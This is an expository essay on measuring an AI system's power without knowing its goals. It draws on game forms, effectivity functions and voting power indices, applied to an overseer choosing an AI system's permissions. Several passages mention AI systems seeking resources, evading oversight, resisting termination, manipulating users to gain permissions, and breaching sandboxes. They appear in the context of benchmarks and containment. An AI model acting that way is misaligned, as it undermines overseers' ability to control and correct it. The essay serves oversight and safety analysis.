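# Measuring an AI system's power independently of its goals

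## What it means to measure power without knowing goals

The power of an AI system, like that of a voter or a committee, is its ability to influence what happens. A goal-independent measure of power quantifies that ability without using information about what the system wants. Political scientists and game theorists proposed the earlier measures to compare voters and institutions, and computer scientists have since proposed others for artificial agents. Researchers disagree, both within and between these fields, about what such a measure should count, and some doubt that a sound measure can leave out preferences.

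People need to measure power without knowing goals when they decide what an AI system may use and do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, from permissions, its authorisations to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction, giving internet connectivity and cloud computing as examples of the first, and authority to execute code or start financial transactions as examples of the second. An overseer can set both, but usually cannot look up the system's goals, because training produced them and no programmer wrote them down.

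Testing may not reveal a system's goals either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives two reasons why developers might remain unsure of them before deployment: high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, and it may be hard to confirm that training has instilled the intended ones until the system has a real opportunity to act. He is undecided about how hard this will be. Goals can also change during use. The user of a "language agent", a program built around a large language model, states the objective in ordinary words, so the same system, with the same permissions, may pursue many different goals in a day.

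Stix and colleagues advise overseers to work on access first, since researchers have not agreed on which abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control, or at what level. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise describes the evidence on both as scattered and unevenly evaluated. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means granting a system only the access its task requires. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) works through an example using a multiple-choice test item. It lists the affordances and permissions a system would need to carry out the wrong answers, then removes those that the right answer does not need. In this example, removing two permissions is enough to stop the system from overclassifying information and from possibly leaking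 it to someone without clearance.

Least privilege, however, doesn't determine which permissions to grant when two sets would each suffice for the task and neither contains the other. The overseer then has to compare how much each set would let the system do, whatever its goals are.

### Agents, outcomes and game forms

Tarsney roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the standard philosophical theory that agency is the capacity for action that goals and other mental states explain. They then adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This proposal doesn't require anyone to find a goal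 represented inside the system, but it gives an overseer who has seen little of the system's behaviour little basis for ascribing any goal to it.

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's database and has to install an upgrade. An analyst might distinguish three outcomes: the data survive and the service runs, the data survive and the service is down, or the data are lost. An outcome is an end state that the analyst chooses to distinguish from others, and a finer analysis could split the second outcome by how long the service is down. An event is a set of outcomes, so "the data survive" is an event made up of the first two.

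A strategy specifies what the agent does at each point where it has a choice. Where chance plays a part, a strategy produces a lottery, a probability distribution over the outcomes. Making a backup before the upgrade might produce the lottery (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), so the data would survive with probability 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99. Tarsney writes L(t, s) for the lottery that strategy s produces in decision tree t, and 𝓛(t) for the set of all lotteries available to the agent at the start of that tree. Strategies may randomise, so an agent that can produce two lotteries can also produce any mixture of them. In his framework, power is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes and events, and an agent has more of it when it can produce a wider range of lotteries. Much of the dispute over how to measure power is about what "wider" should mean.

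Most systems share the world with other agents, and for this game theorists use the game form. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, define it by four components:

- a set of players N
- a set of strategies Σᵢ for each player i
- a set of outcomes S
- an outcome function o that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies

The strategies account for the order of moves. If the database system can request either an upgrade or a deletion, and a human overseer answers after seeing the request, each of her strategies is a complete rule for answering. She has four: always approve, always refuse, approve only the upgrade, or approve only the deletion. If chance also matters, the outcome function can return a lottery over outcomes instead of a single outcome.

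This list includes nothing about what anyone wants. In *Power in Game Forms*, Miller (2007) describes a game form as a game with all information about preferences removed, and credits the concept to Allan Gibbard, who introduced it in 1973 to prove a theorem about voting. Adding each player's preferences over the outcomes turns the game form back into a game. Giving the database system a new goal therefore changes the game but may leave the game form unchanged.

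### Ability, propensity, exercise and luck

An agent's ability is what it could bring about if it tried, while its propensity is what it tends to do, given the goals it has. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same contrast and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI as a reason to examine tendencies as well as capabilities. Stix and colleagues define a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform when evaluators have elicited its best performance and given it sufficient resources, and its propensities as the behaviours it tends to display under real conditions of use.

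The difference shows up in the mathematics of testing. In a standard model of ability, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take from the psychology of examinations, the probability that a subject succeeds on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the subject's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a fixes how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. A tendency such as caution behaves differently, since a subject can have too little of it or too much. For propensities they therefore multiply two such curves:

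P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − bₗ)) · σ(a(bᵤ − θ)).

The resulting curve is a hill, with success likely when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ. A scales the peak to 1, and the slopes are made steeper for narrow intervals. One of the paper's items offers $10 for certain, $30 with probability 0.5 or $500 with probability 0.01. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15 against $10 and $5. A reckless subject may choose the $500 and a timid one the $10, even if both can calculate the expected values. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that a higher tendency never reduces success, the hill turns back into the ability curve.

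Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that existing tests of propensity often confound it with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. They propose using easy questions, on which limited capability should not affect the results. Measuring ability instead requires keeping the system's inclinations from limiting its performance, and using easy questions cannot do that.

Power-seeking is a propensity, so measuring it doesn't show how much power a model has. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that has a model act as an autonomous system administrator under least privilege, counts behaviour in which the model tries to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its tasks require. A model could do none of this and still have access to every server in the company, or try at every opportunity and gain nothing. An overseer judging the risk would want to measure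 both power and power-seeking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks which control-undermining capabilities systems have and, separately, how often and why they use them.

A system can have a power it never uses. Braham's dissertation, *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004), compares power to solubility: a grain of salt is soluble even if it never meets water. Likewise, the United States Congress can override a presidential veto by a two-thirds majority, and it has that power even under a president who never vetoes anything. Braham and the economist Manfred Holler, who co-wrote the dissertation's second chapter, follow the political theorist Peter Morriss in using the term "exercise fallacy" for the inference that an unused power doesn't exist. They add that unwillingness to use a power doesn't remove it either: a castaway who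 detests Wagner will never play the recording of *Parsifal* he has with him, but he is able to play it because he has a working computer. An overseer who reads a clean log therefore learns only what a system has done so far with its permissions.

An agent can also get what it wants without having power. Braham gives the example of a slave whose preferences always match his master's. The slave always gets his way but may have no power at all. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes and criticises the terms that the political philosopher Brian Barry introduced for such cases. Barry defines an actor's luck as the chance that things turn out as it wishes when it makes no effort, and its decisiveness as the amount by which an effort would raise that chance. Suppose the AI system wants the database to stay online. If the probability of this is 0.90 without the system's efforts and 0.95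 with them, the system has luck of 0.90 and decisiveness of 0.05. Its success rate of 95 per cent is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Barry then counts an actor as more powerful if it remains decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences among others.

Lukes and Haglund question where Keith Dowding draws the line between power and luck. Dowding held that capitalists are "systematically lucky" because politicians serve their interests without being asked. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses, and that outcomes which match capitalists' interests year after year cannot plausibly be chance. If they are right, an observer cannot classify a result as luck just because the agent made no visible effort to obtain it.

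### Three senses of "independent of goals"

Barry's and Dowding's definitions also show that "independent of goals" is ambiguous. Both vary the preferences of everyone else but still refer to the actor getting what it wants. The phrase can mean any of three things, and a measure can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Measuring power without knowing goals may mean using a formula that has no term for the agent's own goals. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, require this because they hold that power is an ability to affect outcomes and that a formula containing the agent's preferences measures something else. Such a formula can still include goals that the agent might have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for example, bases its measure of a person's power on the effective number of goals that the person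 could attain. The underlying models are expected to be built mostly from statistical data about human goals, without data on the particular individual.

Measuring power without knowing goals may instead mean that the score stays the same when the agent's goals change. A formula that leaves out goals does not guarantee this, because other people respond to what they think an agent wants, and their responses can change its options. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, cite Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy depended on how foreign governments expected him to use imported parts and chemicals, and when he changed course, the United States changed its response. A formula based only on his options would have given him different scores before and after the change. The same can happen to an AI system, since an overseer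 who comes to distrust it may cut its permissions. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could also gain permissions by manipulating poorly informed users.

Conversely, a formula can mention an agent's goal and still give a score that doesn't depend on it. If an agent can name any one of four prizes and receive it for certain, its "probability of getting the prize it wants" is 1 whichever prize it wants.

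Finally, independence may mean that an evaluator can estimate the score without knowing the system's goals. An overseer needs this sense because, as Tarsney argues, a notion of power meant for predicting an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals cannot itself depend on those goals. The evaluator can ignore goals if she can read the available actions and their effects off the permission set. But if she has to test what the system can do, the result depends on whether the system tries, which may depend on its goals. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its best performance. If elicitation fails, the system's goals affect the score through the test results, even though the formula doesn't include them.

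### Two permission sets

A small example shows how the measures disagree. An AI system can affect which of four outcomes occurs, w1, w2, w3 or w4, and no other player acts. The overseer must choose between two permission sets. Set A gives the system two actions, each of which produces one outcome for certain. Set B gives it four actions, where action i produces outcome wi with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1.

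| Permission set | Action | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Permission set A lets the system choose with certainty between outcomes w1 and w2, but it can never reach w3 or w4. Permission set B lets it make any of the four outcomes the most likely, but it cannot guarantee any of them or rule any out. The overseer does not know how the system ranks the four outcomes. Which permission set gives the system more power?

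There are four views of how to measure power. Miller, with Braham and Holler, holds that power depends only on the rules and the players' options, which together make up the game form. Napel and Widgrén hold that when players act strategically, their influence also depends on their preferences and on how they respond to one another, so a measure has to include these too. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, have proposed measuring power by how well an agent could do on average across many goals it might have. On the fourth view, power is the information that flows from actions to outcomes, or how much an observer who saw only the outcome could learn about which action the agent had taken.

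## The view that power lies in the rules and options alone

Nicholas Miller set out this view in a 1982 essay, also titled *Power in Game Forms*. He defines power as an actor's capacity, alone or more often together with others, to bring about or prevent outcomes. A game form is enough to assess that capacity because it shows which combinations of choices lead to which outcomes. Preferences matter later, in predicting how the players will use their power.

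Suppose an AI system must request either an upgrade or a deletion of a database, and the overseer then answers by applying one of her four rules.

| | Always approve | Always refuse | Approve only the upgrade | Approve only the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System requests upgrade | upgraded | unchanged | upgraded | unchanged |
| System requests deletion | deleted | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |

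Miller identifies power in such a table by which outcomes each strategy excludes. A strategy is potent if it excludes at least one outcome, meaning that the outcome does not appear in its row or column. Such a strategy gives the player preclusive power. The system has this power because it can preclude deletion by requesting an upgrade. A strategy is decisive for an outcome if it excludes all the others, and such a strategy gives the player affirmative power. The overseer's rule "always refuse" is decisive for "unchanged", so she has what Miller calls veto power. She cannot bring about an upgrade alone, since the system may request a deletion instead.

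An effectivity function lists these powers systematically. Game theorists call any group of players a coalition, even if it has only one member. Kroupa and Teheux put an event X on the list of coalition C under this condition:

there is a joint strategy σ of C such that o(σ, τ) ∈ X for every joint strategy τ of the other players,

where o is the outcome function. Three outcomes make eight events, counting the empty event, which contains no outcome, and the full event, which contains all three. The system can force three of the eight: "upgraded or unchanged", "deleted or unchanged", and the full event. The overseer can force those three, and also "unchanged" and "upgraded or deleted". Since her list contains the whole of the system's list, she is at least as powerful by Miller's test of set inclusion. Miller notes that this test cannot compare every pair of coalitions.

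Some rules hold for every game form. Nobody can force the empty event, everybody can force the full event, and a coalition that can force an event can also force any larger event containing it. If two coalitions share no members, and one can force X and the other can force Y, together they can force the overlap of X and Y.

An effectivity function loses information because it records only guarantees. If the overseer had only the two blanket rules, "always approve" and "always refuse", she could force the same five events as she can with all four rules. But with all four she can also let upgrades through while stopping deletions, which is the main reason to have her review requests.

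### Forcing an event and having a reply

A player can force an event if a single strategy brings it about whatever the others do. Having a reply requires less, because a different strategy may work against each thing the others might do. In the game Matching Pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. Whatever one player shows, the other has one choice that would produce a match and one that would produce a mismatch. But neither player can force a match or a mismatch, as Wang (2026) points out in *Beyond Ability*.

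A player who sees the other player's coin first can force a match. Her strategies, like the overseer's, are rules for responding, so "copy whatever he shows" is a single strategy that always works. A matching reply therefore helps a player only if she knows what the other player has shown.

The distinction disappears in some game forms. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (2022) defines a two-player game form as tight if, whenever a player can bring about an event by replying to each opposing strategy, that player also has a single strategy that forces it. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) proves that a two-player game form is "determined" exactly when, for every event, player 1 can force it or player 2 can force its complement. These conditions are equivalent because a player has a reply to every opposing strategy exactly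 when the opponent cannot force the complement. The overseer's game form satisfies them, but Matching Pennies does not.

This matters for containing an AI system. Wang distinguishes four positions a coalition can be in with respect to an event:

- full control: it can force both the event and its complement
- positive determination: it can force only the event
- adverse determination: it can force only the complement
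- full inability: it can force neither

Wang suggests that a robust sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, may require the AI system to have full inability over critical safety variables. Wang argues that a system unable to force a breach might still be able to force the absence of one and use that as leverage.

Full inability is a weak safeguard, however. Both players in Matching Pennies have it, yet the coins sometimes match. Similarly, an AI system with one guess at a password cannot force a breach, but no choice of password rules out a lucky guess. The overseer would do better to check whether she can force "no breach" herself. If she can, the system cannot force a breach, because the two strategies played together would have to produce both a breach and no breach. In game forms that are not determined, however, the system may be unable to force a breach even when the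 overseer cannot force "no breach".

### The Penrose-Banzhaf measure

A power index reduces the lists in an effectivity function to one number for each player. The best-known indices were developed for votes on a bill, which either passes or fails. A coalition wins if its members can pass the bill by voting yes. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit the first scientific treatment to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who wrote in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of Penrose's work in 1965.

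The Penrose-Banzhaf measure takes all the coalitions that the other voters could form and finds the share in which one voter's joining turns a loss into a win. Each such case is a swing. With n voters, the others can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, including the empty one, so a voter i with ηᵢ swings has the score

β′ᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Each shareholder can join any of four coalitions of the others.

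| Shareholder | Coalitions of the others that she turns from losing to winning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 votes | {49}, {1}, {49, 1} | 3/4 |
| 49 votes | {50} | 1/4 |
| 1 vote | {50} | 1/4 |

The shareholder with 49 votes and the shareholder with 1 vote are equally powerful. Either can give the largest shareholder the majority she lacks, and the two of them cannot pass anything without her. Braham and Holler report the same scores for a three-player game with the same winning coalitions. Voting weight is therefore a poor guide to voting power, a point that Felsenthal and Machover trace to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787.

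The measure can also compare two voting rules. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover considers a committee of seven. If the committee requires unanimity, a member is decisive only when all six others vote yes, which is one case in 64. Under simple majority, she is decisive when exactly three of the six vote yes, which is 20 cases in 64. Members are equals under both rules, but each has 20 times as much influence under majority rule. The Shapley-Shubik index, another well-known power index, gives every member 1/7 in both cases. Machover explains the difference by distinguishing influence over the outcome from a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. He argues that influence depends only on the structure of the voting rule, not on payoffs, and that it makes sense even for secret ballots, where voters cannot enforce a bargain.

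The Penrose-Banzhaf score is also a probability. If every other voter tosses a fair coin to decide between yes and no, it is the chance that the remaining voter is decisive. Penrose linked this to success. If r is the probability that a voter ends up on the winning side, then

r − 1/2 = β′/2.

The shareholder with 50 votes is on the winning side with probability 7/8, and each of the others with probability 5/8. A voter whose vote never matters is still on the winning side half the time, so the formula separates influence from luck in Barry's sense.

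But the coin tosses are an assumption about behaviour that the voting rule does not imply. Banzhaf at first disclaimed any assumption about how likely different combinations of votes were. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no justification for counting the combinations equally. Penrose defended the coin-toss assumption by arguing that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict.

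Its effect on the scores can be large. Suppose the 49-vote shareholder always opposes the 50-vote shareholder, who votes yes half the time, while the small shareholder still votes at random. The small shareholder now decides the result whenever the largest votes yes, so she is decisive in half of all votes instead of a quarter. The 49-vote shareholder is still decisive in a quarter. Their scores are no longer equal, although the rules and voting weights have not changed. We can work out where the swings are from the game form, but not how often each will arise.

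### Braham and Holler's argument

Braham and Holler give the most explicit defence of leaving preferences out. Power, they conclude, resides "in, and only in, a game form". Their argument has four steps:

1. Power is a generic ability to affect outcomes.
2. A player can have an ability without exercising it or wanting to.
3. A measure of a player's power must therefore exclude her preferences about the outcomes she can affect.
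4. Power therefore belongs to the game form and not to the game.

Braham and Holler begin by defining a player's power as what would happen if she wanted a certain result and acted on it, whatever she actually wants. She doesn't have to be able to secure any single outcome, as long as her choice makes a difference to what happens. Braham and Holler don't regard this as the only correct use of the word "power". Someone who uses the word for a player's expected effect on actual events can therefore reject the definition, and the rest of the argument won't apply to them.

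There is still a good reason to adopt this view. Braham observes that people who design voting rules usually care about how the rules allocate power, whatever issues come up later and whether or not the members want that power. An overseer choosing an AI system's permissions is in a similar position. If she included the system's preferences in the measure, she could no longer tell how much of its power came from the permissions, which are the part she controls.

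The second step is hard to deny in ordinary cases, such as the castaway who detests Wagner. It is harder to apply if he has a phobia so severe that he could never choose to play the recording. Braham and Holler answer that playing it is then not one of his strategies, so his game form differs from that of a castaway who merely finds Wagner dull.

This answer saves the second step but makes psychology relevant again when someone specifies the game form. This is a serious difficulty for AI systems. Suppose training has made a model refuse a certain request every time. An analyst who goes by the model's permissions will list compliance among its strategies, while one who treats the refusal like a phobia will leave compliance out. The two analysts will give the same system different scores under the same rules.

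If we accept the first two steps, the third follows for the player's actual preferences, but it does not rule out a measure that varies her preferences hypothetically. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) describes one such measure, which Görlach and Motz proposed in 2024. It quantifies a player's power by how much the probabilities of the outcomes change when other preferences replace her own. De Luca reports that in voting it reduces to the classical indices, including Banzhaf's. A measure that requires predicting how people with given preferences will play can therefore produce the same numbers as one that uses only the game form, so the success of the classical indices in voting does not show which account of power is right.

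The fourth step goes further than the argument supports. In a footnote, Braham and Holler set aside whether a measure of one player's power should account for other players' preferences. A game form excludes everyone's preferences, so they need another premise to conclude that power depends on the game form alone. The difference between being unwilling and being unable doesn't supply that premise, since a player who is willing to act may still fail because of how others respond. Napel and Widgrén reply that influence depends on these responses.

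Braham and Holler discuss power over other people, such as the ability to extract concessions. They argue that this power depends on what the players know, which they treat as part of the game form. That is plausible for some bargains, since a player who doesn't know what offers others have rejected may concede more. But a threat also works only if the other person dislikes the threatened outcome, and a game form doesn't include the players' preferences.

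Someone who accepts all four steps still has to choose an index. Braham and Holler say that ascribing power to a player is different from saying how much she has, and that an index combines such ascriptions in some way. Three indices that all leave out preferences give different values for their three-player game. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Holler's own Public Good Index, which counts only winning coalitions that need all their members, gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

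### Scoring the two permission sets

The two permission sets from the earlier example involve no voting and no other player, so an analyst can score them by the events the AI system can force. The four outcomes w1 to w4 make 16 events. If we treat chance as an opponent, the system can force an event only if one of its actions makes that event certain. The score is the share of the 16 events that the system can force. It is a simple illustration of the game-form view, not an established index, and it resembles the counts of options that some economists use to measure freedom of choice.

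Under permission set A, the system can guarantee w1 with action 1 and w2 with action 2, so it can force every event that contains w1 or w2. Four of the 16 events contain neither, so the score is 12/16. Under permission set B, every action could lead to any of the four outcomes. The system can force only the event that contains all four, which happens whatever the system does, so the score is 1/16. On this view, permission set A gives the system far more power.

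Part of that score reflects inevitability instead of choice. A system with a single action that always produces w1 would count as forcing the eight events that contain w1, although it decides nothing. Wang's category of full control corrects this, because it requires the ability to force both an event and its complement. Under A, the system has full control over the eight events that contain exactly one of w1 and w2, so A still ranks above B, under which it has full control over none. The system with a single action also has full control over none.

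A more serious weakness is that the index does not count the ability to change probabilities. Under B, the system can raise the probability of w3 from 0.1 to 0.7 by choosing action 3 instead of action 1, but B scores the same as a system whose only action picks one of the four outcomes at random. The index is also unstable. If each action under A had even a one-in-a-million chance of producing each of the other three outcomes, A's score would drop from 12/16 to 1/16. Since real software sometimes fails, an overseer who applied the index strictly could find that almost every permission set scored 1/16.

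Kroupa and Teheux offer a version of effectivity that comes in degrees. A function f gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1, and a coalition's effectivity for f is the highest value it can guarantee:

E(C, f) = max over σ of min over τ of f(o(σ, τ)).

This does not help B if chance is still treated as the opponent. Every action leaves all four outcomes possible, so the minimum is always the value of the worst one. Worst-case reasoning suits a human opponent who may anticipate the system's move, but it fails here because random outcomes are not chosen to defeat the system.

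One could instead count an event as forced when some action gives it at least a threshold probability t. Permission set A scores 12/16 at any threshold above zero, because each of its actions produces one outcome for certain. The score for B depends on t:

| Threshold t | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.7 | 12/16 | 15/16 |
| above 0.7, up to 0.8 | 12/16 | 11/16 |
| above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 12/16 | 5/16 |
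| above 0.9, up to 1 | 12/16 | 1/16 |

B therefore gives the system more power than A if the overseer accepts a probability of 0.7 as enough, and less if she requires 0.75. The game form contains the probabilities but no threshold, so she has to choose one. If w4 meant losing all the company's data, she would hardly say that a system able to cause it with probability 0.7 had no power over it.

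## The view that influence depends on preferences and strategic response

Whether a probability of 0.7 is high enough depends on how much someone minds the outcome, which a game form does not include. Supporters of preference-based measures also argue that we need to know people's preferences even to work out what a player can do, because that depends on how the other players will respond.

The economist John Harsanyi made an early case for this view in 1962. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl had measured A's power over B by how much A could raise the probability that B does what A wants. Harsanyi added what A gives up to exert this influence and what B would lose by refusing. He called B's loss the strength of A's power.

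Suppose two customers each ask a supplier to work through a holiday, which would cost her £5,000, and each threatens to leave if she refuses. One brings her £60,000 of profit a year and the other £1,000. In both cases she can work or refuse and the customer can stay or leave, so the strategies and possible outcomes are the same. But she has reason to give in only to the more profitable customer. An analyst who knew only the game form could not tell which customer would get his way.

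Braham lists Harsanyi and Dahl among the writers who understand power as power over other people. He replies that power over someone requires an ability to bring about an outcome, since A can get B to act only if A has some means of doing so. Both customers have such a means, but they differ in how well it works, which depends on what the supplier stands to lose.

### The strategic power index

Political scientists studying the European Union in the 1990s made a similar complaint about voting indices. Under the EU's consultation procedure, the Commission proposes a law and every member of the Council can veto it. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) point out that with a five-member Council, several classical indices give the Commission and each Council member the same score of 1/6, even though the Commission alone decides what the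 proposal says.

With Christian Koboldt, they had proposed the strategic power index in 1999 to capture such differences. It represents policies as points, usually on a line. Each player has an ideal point and wants the outcome to be as close to it as possible. For each combination of ideal points and status quo, the analyst works out the equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Averaging over the combinations gives Δᵢ, the expected distance between the outcome and player i's ideal point. The index compares this with Δ_d, the expected distance for an observer whose preferences vary over the same range but who has no say in the decision:

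Ψᵢ = (Δ_d − Δᵢ) / Δ_d.

A player who always gets her ideal point scores 1, and a player who does no better than the observer scores 0.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg apply the index to a game with the same winning coalitions as the three shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes. The game has three equally spaced policies, and the largest shareholder makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one of the others. If that shareholder refuses, the largest can turn to the remaining one, so neither can hold out for a concession. The outcome is always the largest shareholder's ideal point, so her expected distance from the outcome is 0. If ideal points are independent and each policy is equally likely, the other two shareholders and the observer are each 8/9 of a step from the outcome on average. The scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0, whereas the Penrose-Banzhaf measure gave 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

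### Whether the index measures luck

In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2003) object that the average distance between the outcome and a voter's ideal point measures expected success, which may come from luck. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reproduce an earlier example by Napel and Widgrén. Three voters choose by majority among the policies −1, 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0. Voter 1 always wants 0, and each of the others is equally likely to want any of the three policies. The status quo changes only if the other two both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two cases out of nine. Voter 1's average distance is 2/9 and the others' is 4/9, so she appears the most powerful. If she loses her vote and the other two must agree to make a change, the outcome is the same in all nine cases, so she still has the best score.

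Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that the example builds in luck by fixing voter 1's ideal point at the status quo. They argue that if we know nothing about preferences, we should treat the ideal points and the status quo as independent, with every value equally likely, and luck will then average out. Felsenthal and Machover prove a theorem in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that gives this reply some support. In a simple yes-or-no vote with independent random preferences, the strategic power index equals the Penrose-Banzhaf score multiplied by a constant that depends on the space of policies. Subtracting the observer's result removes luck, just as subtracting 1/2 does in Penrose's formula.

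Independence is a poor assumption for an AI system, however, because developers try to train systems to want what their users want. If the training worked, the system would get what it wanted most of the time even with no permissions. An index of average success would count this success as power. We could avoid that by replacing the system's preferences with independent random ones, but then we would no longer be using its actual preferences.

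Schmidtchen and Steunenberg also defend success as a measure in its own right. They understand power as the ability "to get what you want" and hold that the best definition depends on the question. Average success may well be what people care about when they choose a voting rule. But an AI system's overseer needs to know what would happen if its goals differed from hers, and she can't learn that from its success while their goals agree.

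One of Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's own examples shows that a player can gain from her position without having more influence over the outcome. Three legislators vote in turn on raising their salaries, and two votes are enough. All want the raise but would rather not vote for it, so a raise is worth 2 to a legislator who voted against it and 1 to one who voted for it. If it fails, the payoffs are 0 and −1 respectively. The first legislator votes against, knowing that the other two will then both vote in favour. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg conclude that voting indices miss the advantage of moving first. But moving first improves only her payoff, since the other two would pass the raise even if she sincerely opposed it.

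Görlach and Motz (2024) give an even simpler case in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*. With probability 0.9, player 1 receives a whole cake. Otherwise, player 2 proposes how to divide it and, in equilibrium, keeps all of it. Player 1's expected share is nine-tenths of the cake, but their measure gives her a power of zero because the result would be the same if she wanted player 2 to have it.

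### The sensitivity measure

Napel and Widgrén propose measuring instead how far the outcome would move if a player wanted or did something different. They call the result of that hypothetical change the shadow outcome. If x*(λ) is the equilibrium outcome when the players' ideal points are λ = (λ₁, …, λₙ), player i's power in that situation is

Dᵢ(λ) = ∂x*(λ)/∂λᵢ,

the rate at which the outcome moves as her ideal point moves. Her power before anyone knows which situation will arise is the average over a probability distribution P of situations:

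μᵢ = ∫ Dᵢ(λ) dP(λ).

When three voters choose a point on a line by majority, the outcome is the middle voter's ideal point. If her ideal point shifts slightly, the outcome shifts by the same amount, so she scores 1. The other two score 0, however close the outcome is to what they want, because a slight shift in their ideal points doesn't change it. The analyst can instead vary a voter's action rather than her preferences. If every voter decides by tossing a coin, the average effect of changing one voter's vote equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, apart from a change of scale.

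Napel and Widgrén analyze a case with an agenda setter and five voters. The setter proposes a policy between 0 and 1, and if fewer than four voters accept it, the status quo of 0 remains. A voter with ideal point 0.2 accepts anything up to 0.4, because 0.4 is no further from 0.2 than 0 is. The setter needs only four of the five votes, so she has to satisfy only the voter with the second-lowest ideal point, m. She proposes her own ideal point if it is no higher than 2m, and 2m otherwise.

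| Setter's ideal point | m | Outcome | Setter's power | Power of the voter at m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |

When m is 0.2, moving that voter's ideal point to 0.21 raises the outcome from 0.40 to 0.42. Her score is 2 because the outcome moves twice as far as her ideal point.

If all ideal points are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the setter gets her own ideal point with probability 0.625, so her average score is 0.625. In the other 0.375 of cases one voter scores 2, and each of the five is equally likely to be that voter, so each voter's average is 2 × 0.375/5 = 0.15. The setter has more than four times as much influence as any single voter, although the five voters' scores add up to 0.75. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure would treat the setter as a player whose consent is necessary and give her 6/32, against 4/32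 for each voter. This is only one and a half times as much, because the measure doesn't account for who writes the proposal.

Görlach and Motz show that a player can have influence even if a small shift in her preferences doesn't change the outcome. Suppose two players with ideal points 1 and 2 have to agree on a point, and the status quo is 2.5. Player 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Player 2 will accept 1.5 but nothing lower, so player 1 offers 1.5. She would still offer 1.5 if her ideal point moved slightly, so the derivative of the outcome with respect to her ideal point is 0. But if her ideal point were 2, she would offer 2. Görlach and Motz therefore replace a player's preferences with those of each of the other players in turn, and compare the effect on the outcome with the effect the same change would have if the player were a dictator. Here the outcome moves by 0.5, and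 a dictator would have moved it by 1, so player 1's power is 0.5.

### The 2005 exchange

Braham and Holler argued that power belongs to the game form, and they used this argument against both the strategic power index and the sensitivity measure. In their 2005 reply, Napel and Widgrén agreed that power concerns outcomes and not the utility anyone attaches to them, and that the strategic power index wrongly treats average utility as power. But they suggested that Braham and Holler had mistaken this fault for a feature of all strategic measures.

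Their main argument concerns the outcomes a player can select. A player can select an outcome if, given something the others might really do, one of her strategies produces it and another does not. In the earlier example, the AI system requests either an upgrade or a deletion of a database. It can obtain a deletion only if the overseer uses "always approve" or "approve only the deletion". If the overseer never wants the data deleted and chooses her rule accordingly, the system can no longer select deletion, even though the game form is unchanged.

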